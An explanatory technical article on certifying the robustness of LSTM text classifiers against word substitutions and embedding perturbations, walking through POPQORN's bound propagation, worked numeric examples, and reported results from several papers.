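# Certifying the robustness of text classifiers: from perturbed word embeddings to replaced words

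## What a robustness certificate for a text classifier promises

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text to one class from a fixed list. It might label a film review "positive" or "negative", or sort questions by the kind of answer they need. Many text classifiers are neural networks, and a small change of wording can flip their output. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) describe a film review that their model classified as negative. Replacing "found" with "discovered" in the phrase "I've finally found a movie worse than" changed the output to positive. Researchers call the altered text an adversarial example. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) divides the countermeasures into adversarial training (showing the network altered texts while it learns),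 controlling the alterations (for instance by spotting and correcting them), and certification.

A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier outputs the same class for every version of a text in an explicitly stated collection of altered versions, called the perturbation set. Each text needs its own certificate. The certificate does not prove that the class is correct, so a classifier may be certified on a text even if it gives the same wrong class to every version in the set.

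### Words as vectors

A neural network computes with numbers, so a classifier first looks up each word in a table that holds one vector per word, called the word embedding. Jia and colleagues, for example, start from published vectors of 300 numbers each. A text of $m$ words becomes a sequence of vectors $x_1, \dots, x_m$.

The table of word vectors is finite, but the network accepts any vector. It computes an output even for a point halfway between the vectors for "city" and "town", although no text corresponds to that input. There are therefore two ways to define a perturbation set. *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019), which produced the first certificates for LSTM classifiers, lets the vectors move anywhere within a small distance of their original positions. Jia and colleagues list the words allowed at each position, and each such list is called a substitution set. An adversary who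 types text into a classifier can only choose words, so a certificate stated in distances needs a further argument before it applies to that adversary.

### The LSTM update

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, processes the vectors one at a time and carries two further vectors from word to word. The cell state $c$ stores information over long stretches of text. The hidden state $a$ feeds into the next step and, after the last word, into the output layer. At word $k$ the network computes the following, in the form that Ko and colleagues use:

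$$
\begin{aligned}
i_k &= \sigma(W^{ix}x_k + W^{ia}a_{k-1} + b^i) && \text{input gate}\\
f_k &= \sigma(W^{fx}x_k + W^{fa}a_{k-1} + b^f) && \text{forget gate}\\
g_k &= \tanh(W^{gx}x_k + W^{ga}a_{k-1} + b^g) && \text{cell gate}\\
o_k &= \sigma(W^{ox}x_k + W^{oa}a_{k-1} + b^o) && \text{output gate}\\
c_k &= f_k \odot c_{k-1} + i_k \odot g_k && \text{cell state}\\
a_k &= o_k \odot \tanh(c_k) && \text{hidden state}
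\end{aligned}
$$

The matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$ are fixed once training ends. The sigmoid function $\sigma(v) = 1/(1+e^{-v})$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, $\tanh$ maps it to between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Despite its name, the cell gate supplies new content, which the input gate scales. For example, if one entry has an old cell state of 1.0, a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.5 and a cell gate of −0.4, its new cell state is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.7. An output gate of 0.5 then gives a hidden state of 0.5 × tanh(0.7), or about 0.30.

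After the last word, the output layer turns the hidden state into one score per class, $F = W^F a_m + b^F$, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

Two properties of this update make proofs hard. It multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the words, such as $i_k$ and $g_k$, so uncertainty about a word affects both factors of the product. A change at word $k$ also alters $c_k$ and $a_k$, and through them every gate at every later word.

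Transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, have replaced LSTMs as the strongest text classifiers. LSTMs are still worth studying because attention, the transformer's central operation, also multiplies two quantities that vary with the input. Jia and colleagues bound attention scores with the same product formula they derive for LSTM gates.

### Sorting questions by the answer they ask for

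Ko and colleagues tried their certificates on question classification. The dataset dates from 2002 and comes from *Learning Question Classifiers*, by Li and Roth at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign (UIUC). They wanted to help question-answering systems discard unsuitable answers early. If a system has classified "What Canadian city has the largest population?" as a question about a city, it need only consider cities. Li and Roth took their test questions from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), and the literature calls the dataset both "UIUC" and "TREC".

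Each question has a coarse and a fine label. The six coarse classes are abbreviation, entity, description, human, location and numeric value. These are divided into 50 fine classes; location, for example, covers city, country, mountain, state and "other". Of the 500 test questions, 81 ask for a location, including 18 for a city and three for a country. Li and Roth count 5,500 training questions, but the version described in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "trec"* has 5,452, and *A Convolutional Neural Network for Modelling Sentences* (2014) gives the same number.

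*A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) reports that the questions are short, averaging 10 words with a maximum of 37. The dataset is therefore an easy test for a method whose difficulty grows with every word, and success on it does not imply success on a film review of several hundred words.

Some of the labels are also debatable. Li and Roth point out that "What do bats eat?" could be labeled food, plant or animal, but their annotators gave each question exactly one label. Any accuracy figure on this data, certified or otherwise, therefore counts only the chosen label as correct.

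### The statement that a certificate proves

A toy classifier with two numbers per word is enough to show what has to hold. Take the question "Which city lies on the Danube?", keep every other word fixed, and let the classifier compute

$$ s(x) = x^{(1)} - x^{(2)} - 0.15 $$

from the vector in the place of "city": the first coordinate minus the second, minus 0.15. A positive score means "asks for a city". Four words could stand in that place:

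| Word | Vector | Score | Correct fine class |
|---|---|---|---|
| city | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.85 | city |
| town | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.05 | city |
| village | (0.7, 0.5) | 0.05 | city |
| country | (1.3, 0.4) | 0.75 | country |

"Town" and "village" count as acceptable replacements for "city", and neither changes the question's label. The perturbation set therefore has three members, including the original. All three scores are positive, so the prediction is the same for each, and the three evaluations are enough for a certificate.

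The general form is as follows. Write $S(x)$ for the perturbation set of a text $x$, $y$ for the class that the classifier predicts on $x$, and $F_j$ for the score of class $j$. The certificate states that

$$ \text{for all } x' \in S(x) \text{ and all } j \neq y: \quad F_y(x') > F_j(x'). $$

The margin $M(x')$ is the score of class $y$ minus the highest score among the other classes. The certificate holds exactly when the smallest margin over the perturbation set, $M^*(x) = \min_{x' \in S(x)} M(x')$, is above zero. In the toy example, the score serves as the margin, and $M^* = 0.05$.

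The word "country" shows why the choice of $S(x)$ matters. Its score is 0.75, so the toy classifier wrongly outputs "asks for a city" for "Which country lies on the Danube?". Adding "country" to the perturbation set leaves the smallest margin at 0.05, so the certificate remains valid, but it now also proves that the classifier makes this mistake. Under the six coarse classes, the same proof would be desirable because both questions ask for a location. Whoever draws up the perturbation set therefore has to decide, before any computation starts, whether the prediction should stay constant given the labels.

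### Why a failed attack proves little

With only three candidate words, testing each one can prove robustness, but real perturbation sets quickly become too large for this. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, allowed up to three typing errors per sentence, each a slip to a neighbouring key. The sentence "you've seen them a million times" has 2,951 altered versions, and the sentence with the most versions in their test set has 1,436,026. Jia and colleagues let every word of a film review change at once, which gives their reviews a median of $10^{31}$ possible versions, far too many to check one by one.

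An attack searches part of the perturbation set for a counterexample, a version of the text on which the prediction changes. One counterexample is enough to refute the certificate. If the search finds none, it shows only that the versions it tried don't change the prediction, which can fall far short of a proof that no version does.

Huang and colleagues measured the gap on a set just small enough to enumerate. Their classifier was a shallow convolutional network, which slides small filters along the sentence and, unlike the LSTM, has no recurrent state. They trained it against HotFlip, an attack that uses the network's gradients to pick the most damaging character swaps. On film-review sentences with up to three typing errors, the network kept 74.9% accuracy under HotFlip. When they tested every possible version, the network classified all versions correctly for only 25.8% of the sentences.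 HotFlip had therefore missed an existing counterexample for almost half of the test set. One that it missed was "sern" for "seen" in the sentence above, which turned a negative prediction into a positive one.

### Three accuracies and how they nest

Publications commonly report four figures for a whole test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered texts that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right under every allowed change. Researchers want this figure but can rarely compute it. Accuracy under attack is the share that the classifier gets right and for which one particular search finds no counterexample. Certified accuracy is the share that it gets right and for which a method also produces a certificate. Where enumeration is possible, Huang and colleagues call robust accuracy "oracle" accuracy, and *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations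 via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020) uses the term "exhaustive accuracy".

The last three figures nest for a simple reason. If a text is correctly classified and certified, it is correct under every allowed change. If it is correct under every allowed change, no search within the perturbation set can break it. Counting texts at each stage gives

$$ \text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}. $$

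Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack bound robust accuracy from below and above only when both are measured on the same texts with the same perturbation set. An attack that uses perturbations outside the set can push accuracy under attack below robust accuracy, so it is no longer an upper bound. Dividing the number of texts still classified correctly under attack by the number classified correctly before it inflates accuracy under attack, so the result can't be compared with a certified accuracy computed over all texts.

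Jia and colleagues report both bounds on robust accuracy for a bidirectional LSTM, which processes the text in both directions. They used 1,000 film reviews and a genetic attack, which keeps a population of altered reviews and recombines the most promising ones over 40 rounds. The last column below gives the difference between the two accuracies as a number of reviews.

| How they trained the LSTM | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Reviews left undecided |
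|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.0% | 6.9% | 69 |
| With randomly altered reviews added | 0.0% | 33.0% | 330 |
| To keep the certificate's bounds tight | 63.0% | 64.7% | 17 |

An undecided review is one that the attack could not break and the method could not certify. For the LSTM in the bottom row, the lower and upper bounds are so close that robust accuracy is practically known. For the LSTM trained on altered reviews, robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 33.0%. A paper would have to report both numbers to show this, since the 33.0% alone could be mistaken for a measurement when it is only an upper bound.

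### Soundness, and its price

A certification method is sound if it never certifies an input whose perturbation set contains a counterexample. Soundness is the only property a method must have, because without it the method's certificates do not guarantee robustness.

Sound methods avoid enumeration by enclosing the perturbation set in a larger, simpler region and computing a lower bound $L$ on the margin over that region. Because the region contains the whole perturbation set, $L$ is also at or below $M^*$. If $L$ is above zero, $M^*$ is too, and the certificate holds. If $L$ is zero or negative, the result is inconclusive. A counterexample may exist, or $L$ may be that low only because the region includes points that correspond to no allowed text.

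The toy classifier shows the second possibility. The smallest upright rectangle containing the vectors for "city", "town" and "village" spans 0.7 to 1.0 in the first coordinate and 0.0 to 0.6 in the second. The lowest score in the rectangle is 0.7 − 0.6 − 0.15 = −0.05, at the corner (0.7, 0.6), so the method does not issue a certificate, although every allowed word scores at least 0.05. That corner combines the first coordinate of "village" with the second coordinate of "town", and no word has that vector.

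A complete method would certify every robust input, but Huang and colleagues note that such methods amount to exhaustive enumeration and scale badly. A general shortcut is also unlikely. Ko and colleagues cite a proof that, for networks built from the simple ReLU activation, finding the exact smallest harmful perturbation within a distance-based set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case.

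Jia and colleagues enclosed every intermediate number in the network in an interval from its lowest to its highest possible value. They suggest that slack may accumulate in an LSTM because the intervals widen along its long chain of computations. This could explain the 0.0% in the middle row of their results, but so could real counterexamples that the genetic attack never found, and they leave both explanations open.

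## Certifying how far a word vector may move in an LSTM

POPQORN, short for "Propagated-output Quantified Robustness for RNNs", computes a certified radius, a distance within which the word vectors of a text may move while the predicted class provably stays the same. Ko and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019. Besides LSTMs, POPQORN handles "vanilla" RNNs, which have no gates, and gated recurrent units (GRUs), which have fewer gates than LSTMs.

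The exact answer for a text is the distance to the nearest input that changes the prediction. POPQORN computes a lower bound on this distance, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. For example, a counterexample at distance 1.3 proves that the exact distance is at most 1.3. The exact distance lies between the two bounds, just as robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

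### A ball around each word vector

Let $x_k$ be the original vector of word $k$ and $x'_k$ the altered one. The perturbation set contains every sequence of vectors with

$$ \|x'_k - x_k\|_p \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every word } k = 1, \dots, m. $$

Each word vector may thus move anywhere in a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around its original position. The radius is the same for all words, but each vector may move in its own direction. The distance depends on $p$. For $p = 2$, it is the ordinary straight-line distance. For $p = 1$, it is the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates, and for $p = \infty$, it is the largest absolute change in any coordinate.

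The set contains infinitely many inputs, but for a linear function there is a formula for the highest and lowest value over a ball. Hölder's inequality states that $|w \cdot d| \le \|w\|_q \|d\|_p$ whenever $1/p + 1/q = 1$. A linear function $w \cdot x'$ therefore stays between

$$ w \cdot x - \epsilon \|w\|_q \quad \text{and} \quad w \cdot x + \epsilon \|w\|_q, $$

and it reaches both ends somewhere in the ball. For $p = 2$, $q$ is also 2. For $p = 1$, $q$ is $\infty$, and the other way round.

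The toy classifier for "Which city lies on the Danube?" is linear, so this formula is sufficient. Its score for "city" is 0.85, and its weights are $w = (1, -1)$, with a 2-norm of about 1.41. The lowest score in a ball of radius $\epsilon$ is 0.85 − 1.41$\epsilon$, which stays positive up to a radius of about 0.60. The corresponding radius is 0.85 in the 1-norm and 0.425 in the $\infty$-norm. These radii differ only because of the norm, so a radius can be interpreted only if the norm is stated.

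Because an LSTM is far from linear, POPQORN finds linear functions that lie above and below each class score everywhere in the perturbation set, then applies Hölder's inequality to those functions.

### Ranges for the gates

The sum inside each gate's $\sigma$ or $\tanh$ is its pre-activation. For the input gate at word $k$, it is

$$ y^i_k = W^{ix} x'_k + W^{ia} a_{k-1} + b^i, $$

and $y^f_k$, $y^g_k$ and $y^o_k$ are the corresponding sums for the forget, cell and output gates. Before POPQORN can bound a gate, it needs the lowest and highest value that each pre-activation can take. The reason is that no useful straight line stays above $\tanh$ on the whole number axis, but over a short stretch a line can follow the curve closely.

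At the first word, the starting states $a_0$ and $c_0$ are fixed and only the word vector varies, so Hölder's inequality gives the range of the pre-activation directly. For example, if one row of $W^{ix}$ is (3, 4), its 2-norm is 5, and with $\epsilon = 0.1$ that entry of the pre-activation can move by at most 0.5 in either direction.

From the second word on, the previous hidden state also varies. Ko and colleagues obtain the ranges of the hidden and cell states with the same kind of derivation they use for the class scores. The ranges at the first word lead to bounds on $c_1$ and $a_1$, these lead to the ranges at the second word, and so on to the end of the text. Errors can build up because a wide range forces a loose bound on the gates, which makes the next range wider than it needs to be.

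### Planes around a product of gates

In a vanilla RNN, each activation depends on one number, so two straight lines can enclose its curve. In an LSTM, each unit (one entry of the state vectors) also computes three products at every word:

$$ \sigma(y^f_k)\, c_{k-1}, \qquad \sigma(y^i_k)\tanh(y^g_k), \qquad \sigma(y^o_k)\tanh(c_k). $$

They have the form $\sigma(v)z$ or $\sigma(v)\tanh(z)$. Ko and colleagues call this coupling "cross-nonlinearity". The graph of such a product is a curved surface over a rectangle of possible pairs $(v, z)$. POPQORN encloses the surface between two planes:

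$$ \alpha_L v + \beta_L z + \gamma_L \;\le\; \sigma(v)\tanh(z) \;\le\; \alpha_U v + \beta_U z + \gamma_U. $$

The inequalities must hold at every point of the rectangle. A horizontal plane at the product's highest value and another at its lowest always satisfy them, but tilted planes can be much tighter.

For example, when $v$ and $z$ both range from 0 to 1, $\sigma(v)$ rises from 0.5 to 0.731 and $\tanh(z)$ from 0 to 0.762. The best constant bounds on $\sigma(v)\tanh(z)$ are its minimum, 0, reached at $z = 0$, and its maximum, 0.557, reached at $v = z = 1$.

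A tilted lower plane follows from two facts. The first factor is never below 0.5. The curve of $\tanh$ bends downwards between 0 and 1, so it lies on or above the straight line joining its endpoints, which gives $\tanh(z) \ge 0.76z$. Multiplying the two gives

$$ \sigma(v)\tanh(z) \ge 0.38z. $$

For the upper plane, split the product:

$$ \sigma(v)\tanh(z) = 0.5\tanh(z) + (\sigma(v) - 0.5)\tanh(z). $$

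The line $0.8z + 0.064$ lies above $\tanh(z)$ on this range, so the first term is at most $0.4z + 0.032$. In the second term, $\sigma(v) - 0.5$ is at most $v/4$ and $\tanh(z)$ is below 0.8, so their product is at most $0.2v$. Together,

$$ \sigma(v)\tanh(z) \le 0.2v + 0.4z + 0.032. $$

The table compares both kinds of bound at five points.

| $v$ | $z$ | Product | Constant bounds | Planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
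| 0 | 0 | 0.000 | 0 to 0.557 | 0.000 to 0.032 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.000 | 0 to 0.557 | 0.000 to 0.232 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.381 | 0 to 0.557 | 0.380 to 0.432 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.557 | 0 to 0.557 | 0.380 to 0.632 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.288 | 0 to 0.557 | 0.190 to 0.332 |

Averaged over the square, the gap between the planes is 0.142, while the gap between the constants is 0.557, about four times as large. But at the corner $(1, 1)$ the upper plane is looser than the constant upper bound, because it reaches 0.632 and the constant is 0.557.

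The plane's advantage over constant bounds is larger when the same variable appears twice. Suppose a classifier's margin is $\sigma(v)\tanh(z) - 0.3z + 0.05$. With constant bounds, the product is at least 0 and $-0.3z$ is at least −0.3, so the lower bound on the margin is −0.25 and there is no certificate. With the lower plane, the margin is at least $0.38z - 0.3z + 0.05 = 0.08z + 0.05$, which never falls below 0.05, so the certificate holds. The constant bounds ignore that a high $z$ also raises the product. This kind of dependence occurs throughout an LSTM because the same word vector feeds all four gates.

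Ko and colleagues find each plane by solving a constrained optimization problem rather than deriving it by hand. They use gradient descent, which improves a candidate plane in small steps. If the result violates a constraint, for example because an "upper" plane dips below the surface at even one corner of the rectangle, the final certificate may be false. Anyone who reimplements the method therefore needs a check that covers the whole rectangle, since a plane can satisfy the constraints at every sampled point and still violate them elsewhere. Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, later combined sampling and optimization with Fermat's theorem, by which a smooth function's slope is zero at any interior maximum or minimum.

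### Substituting backwards from the score to the words

With ranges and planes in hand, POPQORN starts at the output and works back to the words. The score of class $j$ is a weighted sum of the last hidden state:

$$ F_j = \sum_r W^F_{jr}\, \sigma(y^o_{m,r}) \tanh(c_{m,r}) + b^F_j, $$

where $r$ runs over the units. To find an upper bound on $F_j$, replace each product by a plane. If the weight $W^F_{jr}$ is positive, a larger product means a larger score, so the upper plane is the right one. If the weight is negative, a smaller product means a larger score, so the lower plane must take its place. Using the upper plane throughout would be a mistake: wherever a weight is negative, it would make the supposed upper bound too low.

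Let $\alpha_r$, $\beta_r$ and $\gamma_r$ be the coefficients of the plane chosen for unit $r$. The result is

$$ F_j \le \sum_r W^F_{jr} \left( \alpha_r\, y^o_{m,r} + \beta_r\, c_{m,r} + \gamma_r \right) + b^F_j. $$

The cell state now appears on its own, with weight $W^F_{jr}\beta_r$. By the LSTM update, it equals $\sigma(y^f_{m,r})\,c_{m-1,r} + \sigma(y^i_{m,r})\tanh(y^g_{m,r})$, which introduces the other two products. The same rule determines their planes, using the sign of $W^F_{jr}\beta_r$ instead of that of $W^F_{jr}$.

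After that, only pre-activations and the previous cell state are left. The pre-activations are linear in $x'_m$ and $a_{m-1}$, so inserting their definitions yields a linear function of the last word vector and the two states before it. The hidden state $a_{m-1}$ is again a product of an output gate and a $\tanh$, and the procedure repeats for word $m-1$. Once it has passed the first word, nothing varies except the word vectors:

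$$ F_j(x') \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^m w_{j,k} \cdot x'_k + d_j. $$

The vector $w_{j,k}$ collects the weights on word $k$, and $d_j$ collects the constants, including the contribution of the starting states. Swapping the upper and lower planes throughout gives a linear lower bound on the same score.

A miniature LSTM shows the whole chain in numbers. It reads a single word, represented by one number $u$, which starts at 0.5 and may move by 0.5 either way, so it lies between 0 and 1. The network has one unit, and both of its states start at zero, which removes the forget gate's product. Let the pre-activations of the input and cell gates equal $u$, let that of the output gate equal $1 - u$, and let the class score be the hidden state itself:

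$$ c = \sigma(u)\tanh(u), \qquad F = \sigma(1-u)\tanh(c). $$

All the inputs to these products lie between 0 and 1, so the planes from the worked example apply to both. The output weight is 1, which is positive, so the upper bound on $F$ uses upper planes:

$$
\begin{aligned}
F &\le 0.2(1-u) + 0.4c + 0.032\\
c &\le 0.2u + 0.4u + 0.032 = 0.6u + 0.032\\
F &\le 0.2 - 0.2u + 0.24u + 0.0128 + 0.032 = 0.04u + 0.2448.
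\end{aligned}
$$

The highest value of the last line is 0.285, at $u = 1$, while the true maximum of $F$ is 0.253. Constant bounds would have given 0.370, because they combine the largest output gate, which occurs at $u = 0$, with the largest cell state, which occurs at $u = 1$. In the planes' calculation, these two effects appear as the terms $-0.2u$ and $+0.24u$, which nearly cancel.

### Searching for the largest radius

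Hölder's inequality turns the linear bounds into numbers. The highest value that class $j$'s score can reach is at most

$$ \gamma^U_j(\epsilon) = \sum_{k=1}^m \left( w_{j,k} \cdot x_k + \epsilon \|w_{j,k}\|_q \right) + d_j. $$

The matching lower bound $\gamma^L_j(\epsilon)$ uses the coefficients of the lower linear function and subtracts the $\epsilon$ terms. Let $y$ be the true class. The certificate holds at radius $\epsilon$ if the lowest possible score of $y$ exceeds the highest possible score of every rival:

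$$ \gamma^L_y(\epsilon) > \gamma^U_i(\epsilon) \quad \text{for all } i \ne y. $$

Ko and colleagues write the condition with "greater than or equal", but their search counts a tie as a failure, which agrees with the strict inequality above. If the classifier misclassifies the original text, the condition fails even at $\epsilon = 0$, so there is no radius to report.

For an LSTM, unlike the linear toy classifier, this inequality cannot be solved directly for $\epsilon$, because $w_{j,k}$ and $d_j$ depend on $\epsilon$. A larger ball widens the ranges of the gates, and wider ranges require different planes. POPQORN therefore uses binary search. It picks a starting value of $\epsilon$, computes all the ranges, planes and bounds for it, and checks the inequality. If the inequality holds, it tries a larger value, and otherwise a smaller one. The search stops after a set number of rounds or once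 the remaining interval is narrower than a chosen tolerance.

The answer for the toy classifier is known to be 0.60. A search between 0.5 (holds) and 1.0 (fails) would try 0.75 and 0.625, which both fail, then 0.5625, which holds. It would then continue between 0.5625 and 0.625.

Each successful check in the search certifies that value of $\epsilon$, whatever happened in the other rounds, but a failed check is inconclusive. The paper's flow chart ends by reporting the current $\epsilon$ without specifying that this value must have passed the check. A careful implementation therefore stores and returns the largest value that passed.

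The search can also target one rival class. For a question about a location, it would find the radius within which the classifier provably never outputs "human", even if it might output "entity". The radius against all rivals is the smallest of these targeted radii, so someone concerned about only one confusion can often certify a larger radius.

Comparing separately computed bounds on two scores can make the certified radius smaller than the exact one. Suppose the true class scores $u$ and its only rival scores $u - 1$, where $u$ is again a single number. The true class leads by 1 for every $u$, so the exact radius is infinite. But if $u$ can move by up to $\epsilon$ from its original value $u_0$, the lower bound on the true class's score is $u_0 - \epsilon$ and the upper bound on the rival's is $u_0 - 1 + \epsilon$, so the condition fails once $\epsilon$ reaches 0.5. Bounding the difference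 between the two scores directly would avoid this loss.

### Moving one word and fixing the others

A common $\epsilon$ for all inputs suits video, where camera noise affects every frame. But Ko and colleagues point out that adversaries who attack text and want to escape notice change as few words as possible, so it is critical to know how hard it is to change the output by perturbing a single word.

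If only word $t$ may move, the derivation keeps the term $\epsilon\|w_{j,k}\|_q$ for $k = t$ and drops it for every other word. All gates before word $t$ have fixed values, so they need no planes. From word $t$ on, the calculation proceeds as before, since the change spreads through the states. A separate binary search for each position finds each word's radius.

Each radius applies only when a single word's vector moves. If a question has a radius of 0.3 at its second word and 0.4 at its fifth, the prediction is safe when either vector moves within its own limit and the rest of the question stays fixed. The two certificates do not cover both vectors moving together, even by smaller amounts. That case requires the version with a common $\epsilon$. Its exact radius can't be larger than the exact radius of any single word, because its perturbation set includes all the single-word changes of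 the same size.

### Two questions with a radius for every word

Ko and colleagues applied the single-word version to LSTM classifiers trained on the question classification data. Their main text shows two questions, with a 2-norm radius for every word and punctuation mark. The three smallest radii in each question, which they underlined, are in bold here.

| "What is the name of Roy Roger 's dog ?" | Radius | "What is the fourth highest mountain in the world ?" | Radius |
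|---|---|---|---|
| What | 0.34 | What | **0.47** |
| is | 0.50 | is | 0.75 |
| the | 0.53 | the | 0.95 |
| name | **0.27** | fourth | 0.67 |
| of | 0.39 | highest | **0.48** |
| Roy | **0.19** | mountain | **0.55** |
| Roger | **0.32** | in | 1.19 |
| 's | 1.02 | the | 1.11 |
| dog | 0.67 | world | 0.85 |
| ? | 0.93 | ? | 0.91 |

The coarse class is "entity" for the question about the dog and "location" for the one about the mountain. The entry of 0.55 for "mountain" means the LSTM provably still classifies the question as "location" if the word's vector moves by less than 0.55 in any direction and all other vectors stay fixed.

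Ko and colleagues call the words with the smallest radii the most sensitive. These include "name" and "mountain", which they find consistent with human judgment. They suggest that POPQORN could help show which words matter to a classifier.

The table only partly supports this. To decide what kind of answer the first question asks for, a person would look at "dog", because replacing it with "wife" would make the question ask for a human. Yet "dog" has a radius of 0.67, larger than those of "is", "the" and "of", and only two of the ten entries are larger. In the second question, "What" has the smallest radius of all, although it begins both questions and so can't by itself distinguish a question about a location from one about an entity.

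A certified radius can also be small just because the bounds are loose, not because the word is sensitive. How loose they are probably depends on the word's position. A change in the first word passes through every step of the LSTM, and each step loosens the bounds further, while a change in the last word passes through only one. Consistent with this, the first five radii in the question about the dog average 0.41 and the last five 0.63. In the question about the mountain, the averages are 0.66 and 0.92. The word "the" occurs twice in the mountain question with the same vector, but its radius is 0.95 as the third word and 1.11 as the eighth.

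The same ambiguity affects an experiment on handwritten digits recorded as pen strokes, where each input gives the pen's displacement from its previous position. Ko and colleagues computed a radius for each point and found that later points generally have larger radii. They reason that moving a point shifts only the points after it, so a late change alters less of the digit. However, slack that accumulates over the steps would produce the same trend. Some details suggest that the radii do reflect real sensitivity. In one example of a "1", the starting point has a fairly large radius despite coming first, and in a "4" the radii are small near the end of the first stroke and the start of the second, where a shift affects the shape more.

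Attacking each word separately would help to settle the matter. If the attack also had to move "dog" much further than "Roy", the difference would more plausibly come from the network. The main text reports attacks only for images. It also doesn't give the question classifiers' clean accuracy, network size or source of word vectors, and it refers to an appendix for further example questions.

Most importantly, two examples do not show how robust the LSTM is across the test set. Certified accuracy, for an $\epsilon$ chosen in advance, is the share of the 500 test questions that the LSTM classifies correctly with a radius of at least $\epsilon$. The main text gives neither this share nor an average radius over the questions. It also does not establish whether any other word has a vector within 0.19 of "Roy" or 0.55 of "mountain".

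### How far the radii fall short of the attacks

The best evidence on how loose the bounds are comes from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Ko and colleagues trained twelve recurrent networks that read an image as a sequence of 4, 7 or 14 pieces, each playing the role of a word. All pieces could move at once, each by up to the same $\epsilon$. For comparison, the researchers adapted an attack by Carlini and Wagner to sequences. The attack searches for a small change that alters the prediction. They measured this change by the largest distance that any one piece moved, which is directly comparable to $\epsilon$.

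The table gives the average results for the five LSTMs, in the 2-norm. The last column is the attack's average distance divided by the average certified radius.

| Steps | Units | Certified radius | Attack distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 0.2321 | 1.3321 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.2448 | 1.6888 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 128 | 0.2491 | 1.9379 | 7.8 |
| 7 | 32 | 0.1400 | 1.0733 | 7.7 |
| 14 | 32 | 0.0593 | 0.9088 | 15.3 |

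For the LSTM with 32 units and four steps, the average exact distance therefore lies between 0.23 and 1.33. The ratio of 5.7 reflects both how loose the certificate is and any weakness in the attack, and these results alone don't show how much each contributes.

The trend with length is more informative. From 4 to 14 steps, the attack's distance falls by about a third, while the certified radius falls by about three quarters. If the attack is similarly effective on both networks, most of the drop in the certified radius comes from looser bounds rather than a more fragile network. Some of the drop is unavoidable, because a common $\epsilon$ allows more total movement when there are more pieces, up to $\sqrt{m}\,\epsilon$ in the 2-norm for $m$ pieces. But even the total certified movement falls by half, from 0.46 to 0.22.

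Width has a weaker effect. With four steps, increasing the width from 32 to 128 units raises the attack's distance by 45% but the certified radius by only 7%. The wider LSTMs may well be more robust, but if so, POPQORN can certify little of the gain.

Ko and colleagues also computed a score called CLEVER, which uses how steeply the margin changes near the input to estimate the exact distance. CLEVER gives much larger numbers than POPQORN, for example 0.8302 for the LSTM with 32 units and four steps, but without a guarantee. For the LSTM with 14 steps, measured in the 1-norm, the average CLEVER estimate is 2.49, but the attack succeeded at an average distance of 2.00, so the estimate was too high on average. POPQORN's radius for the same network is 0.18, which is very cautious but consistent with the attack's average.

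The slack should grow from step to step in the same way in the question classifier, since the LSTM update and the planes are the same. The MNIST distances do not apply to it, though, because they let all the pieces of an image move together, whereas the radii for "name" and "mountain" assume that only one word moves.

Running time also grows with length. Using a whole server with 16 Nvidia Tesla K80 graphics processors, Ko and colleagues needed about four hours to certify 1,000 samples for LSTMs with four steps (about 14 seconds per sample) and a day for LSTMs with 14 steps (about 86 seconds per sample). The experiments on networks other than LSTMs needed much less computation, taking about ten hours in total on one Nvidia Titan X.

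LSTMs probably take so long to certify because they require so many planes. With 32 units, 14 steps, three products per unit and two planes per product, a single value of $\epsilon$ can require 2,688 planes, and every new value in the binary search changes the ranges and requires new planes. Processors have become much faster since 2019, so the growth in running time matters more today than the hours themselves. An LSTM with 3.5 times as many steps took about six times as long. The longest question in the TREC data has 37 words, which would require more than twice as many steps as the longest LSTM in these timings.

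## Getting tighter bounds on LSTMs at acceptable cost

POPQORN's bounds get looser and take longer to compute with every additional word. Later methods enclose the gate products more efficiently, choose planes based on their effect on the final margin, or split one hard problem into several easier ones. For the same LSTM and perturbation set, a better method brings the computed lower bound on the margin closer to the true smallest margin, so fewer robust texts get an inconclusive result.

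### Where the slack comes from

The bounds on an LSTM loosen at every gate product. *Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) encloses the possible values of a network's numbers in a zonotope, where each number equals a center plus a weighted sum of error terms that range from −1 to 1. Two numbers can share an error term, which captures how they vary together. Whenever Cert-RNN replaces a curved function with planes, it adds a new error term for the gap between them. Enclosing each operation in $\sigma(v)\tanh(z)$ separately would add three error terms, one each for $\sigma$, $\tanh$ and the multiplication. Du and colleagues estimate that this would triple the error for each such product and double it for each product $\sigma(v)z$. Cert-RNN therefore encloses the whole product in a single step, as POPQORN does.

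Each time step then passes its slack on to the next. As a simplified model, suppose that every step adds 0.01 of new slack and multiplies the slack it receives by a factor $r$:

$$ s_k = r\,s_{k-1} + 0.01. $$

With $r = 0.9$, the slack grows from 0.034 after four steps to 0.077 after 14. With $r = 1.2$, it grows from 0.054 to 0.59 over the same steps. The forget gate is always below 1, so it shrinks the slack carried through the cell state, but the weight matrices can enlarge the slack carried through the hidden state. The real effects of changes at different steps can partly cancel, but slack doesn't, because the method allows for the worst case at each step.

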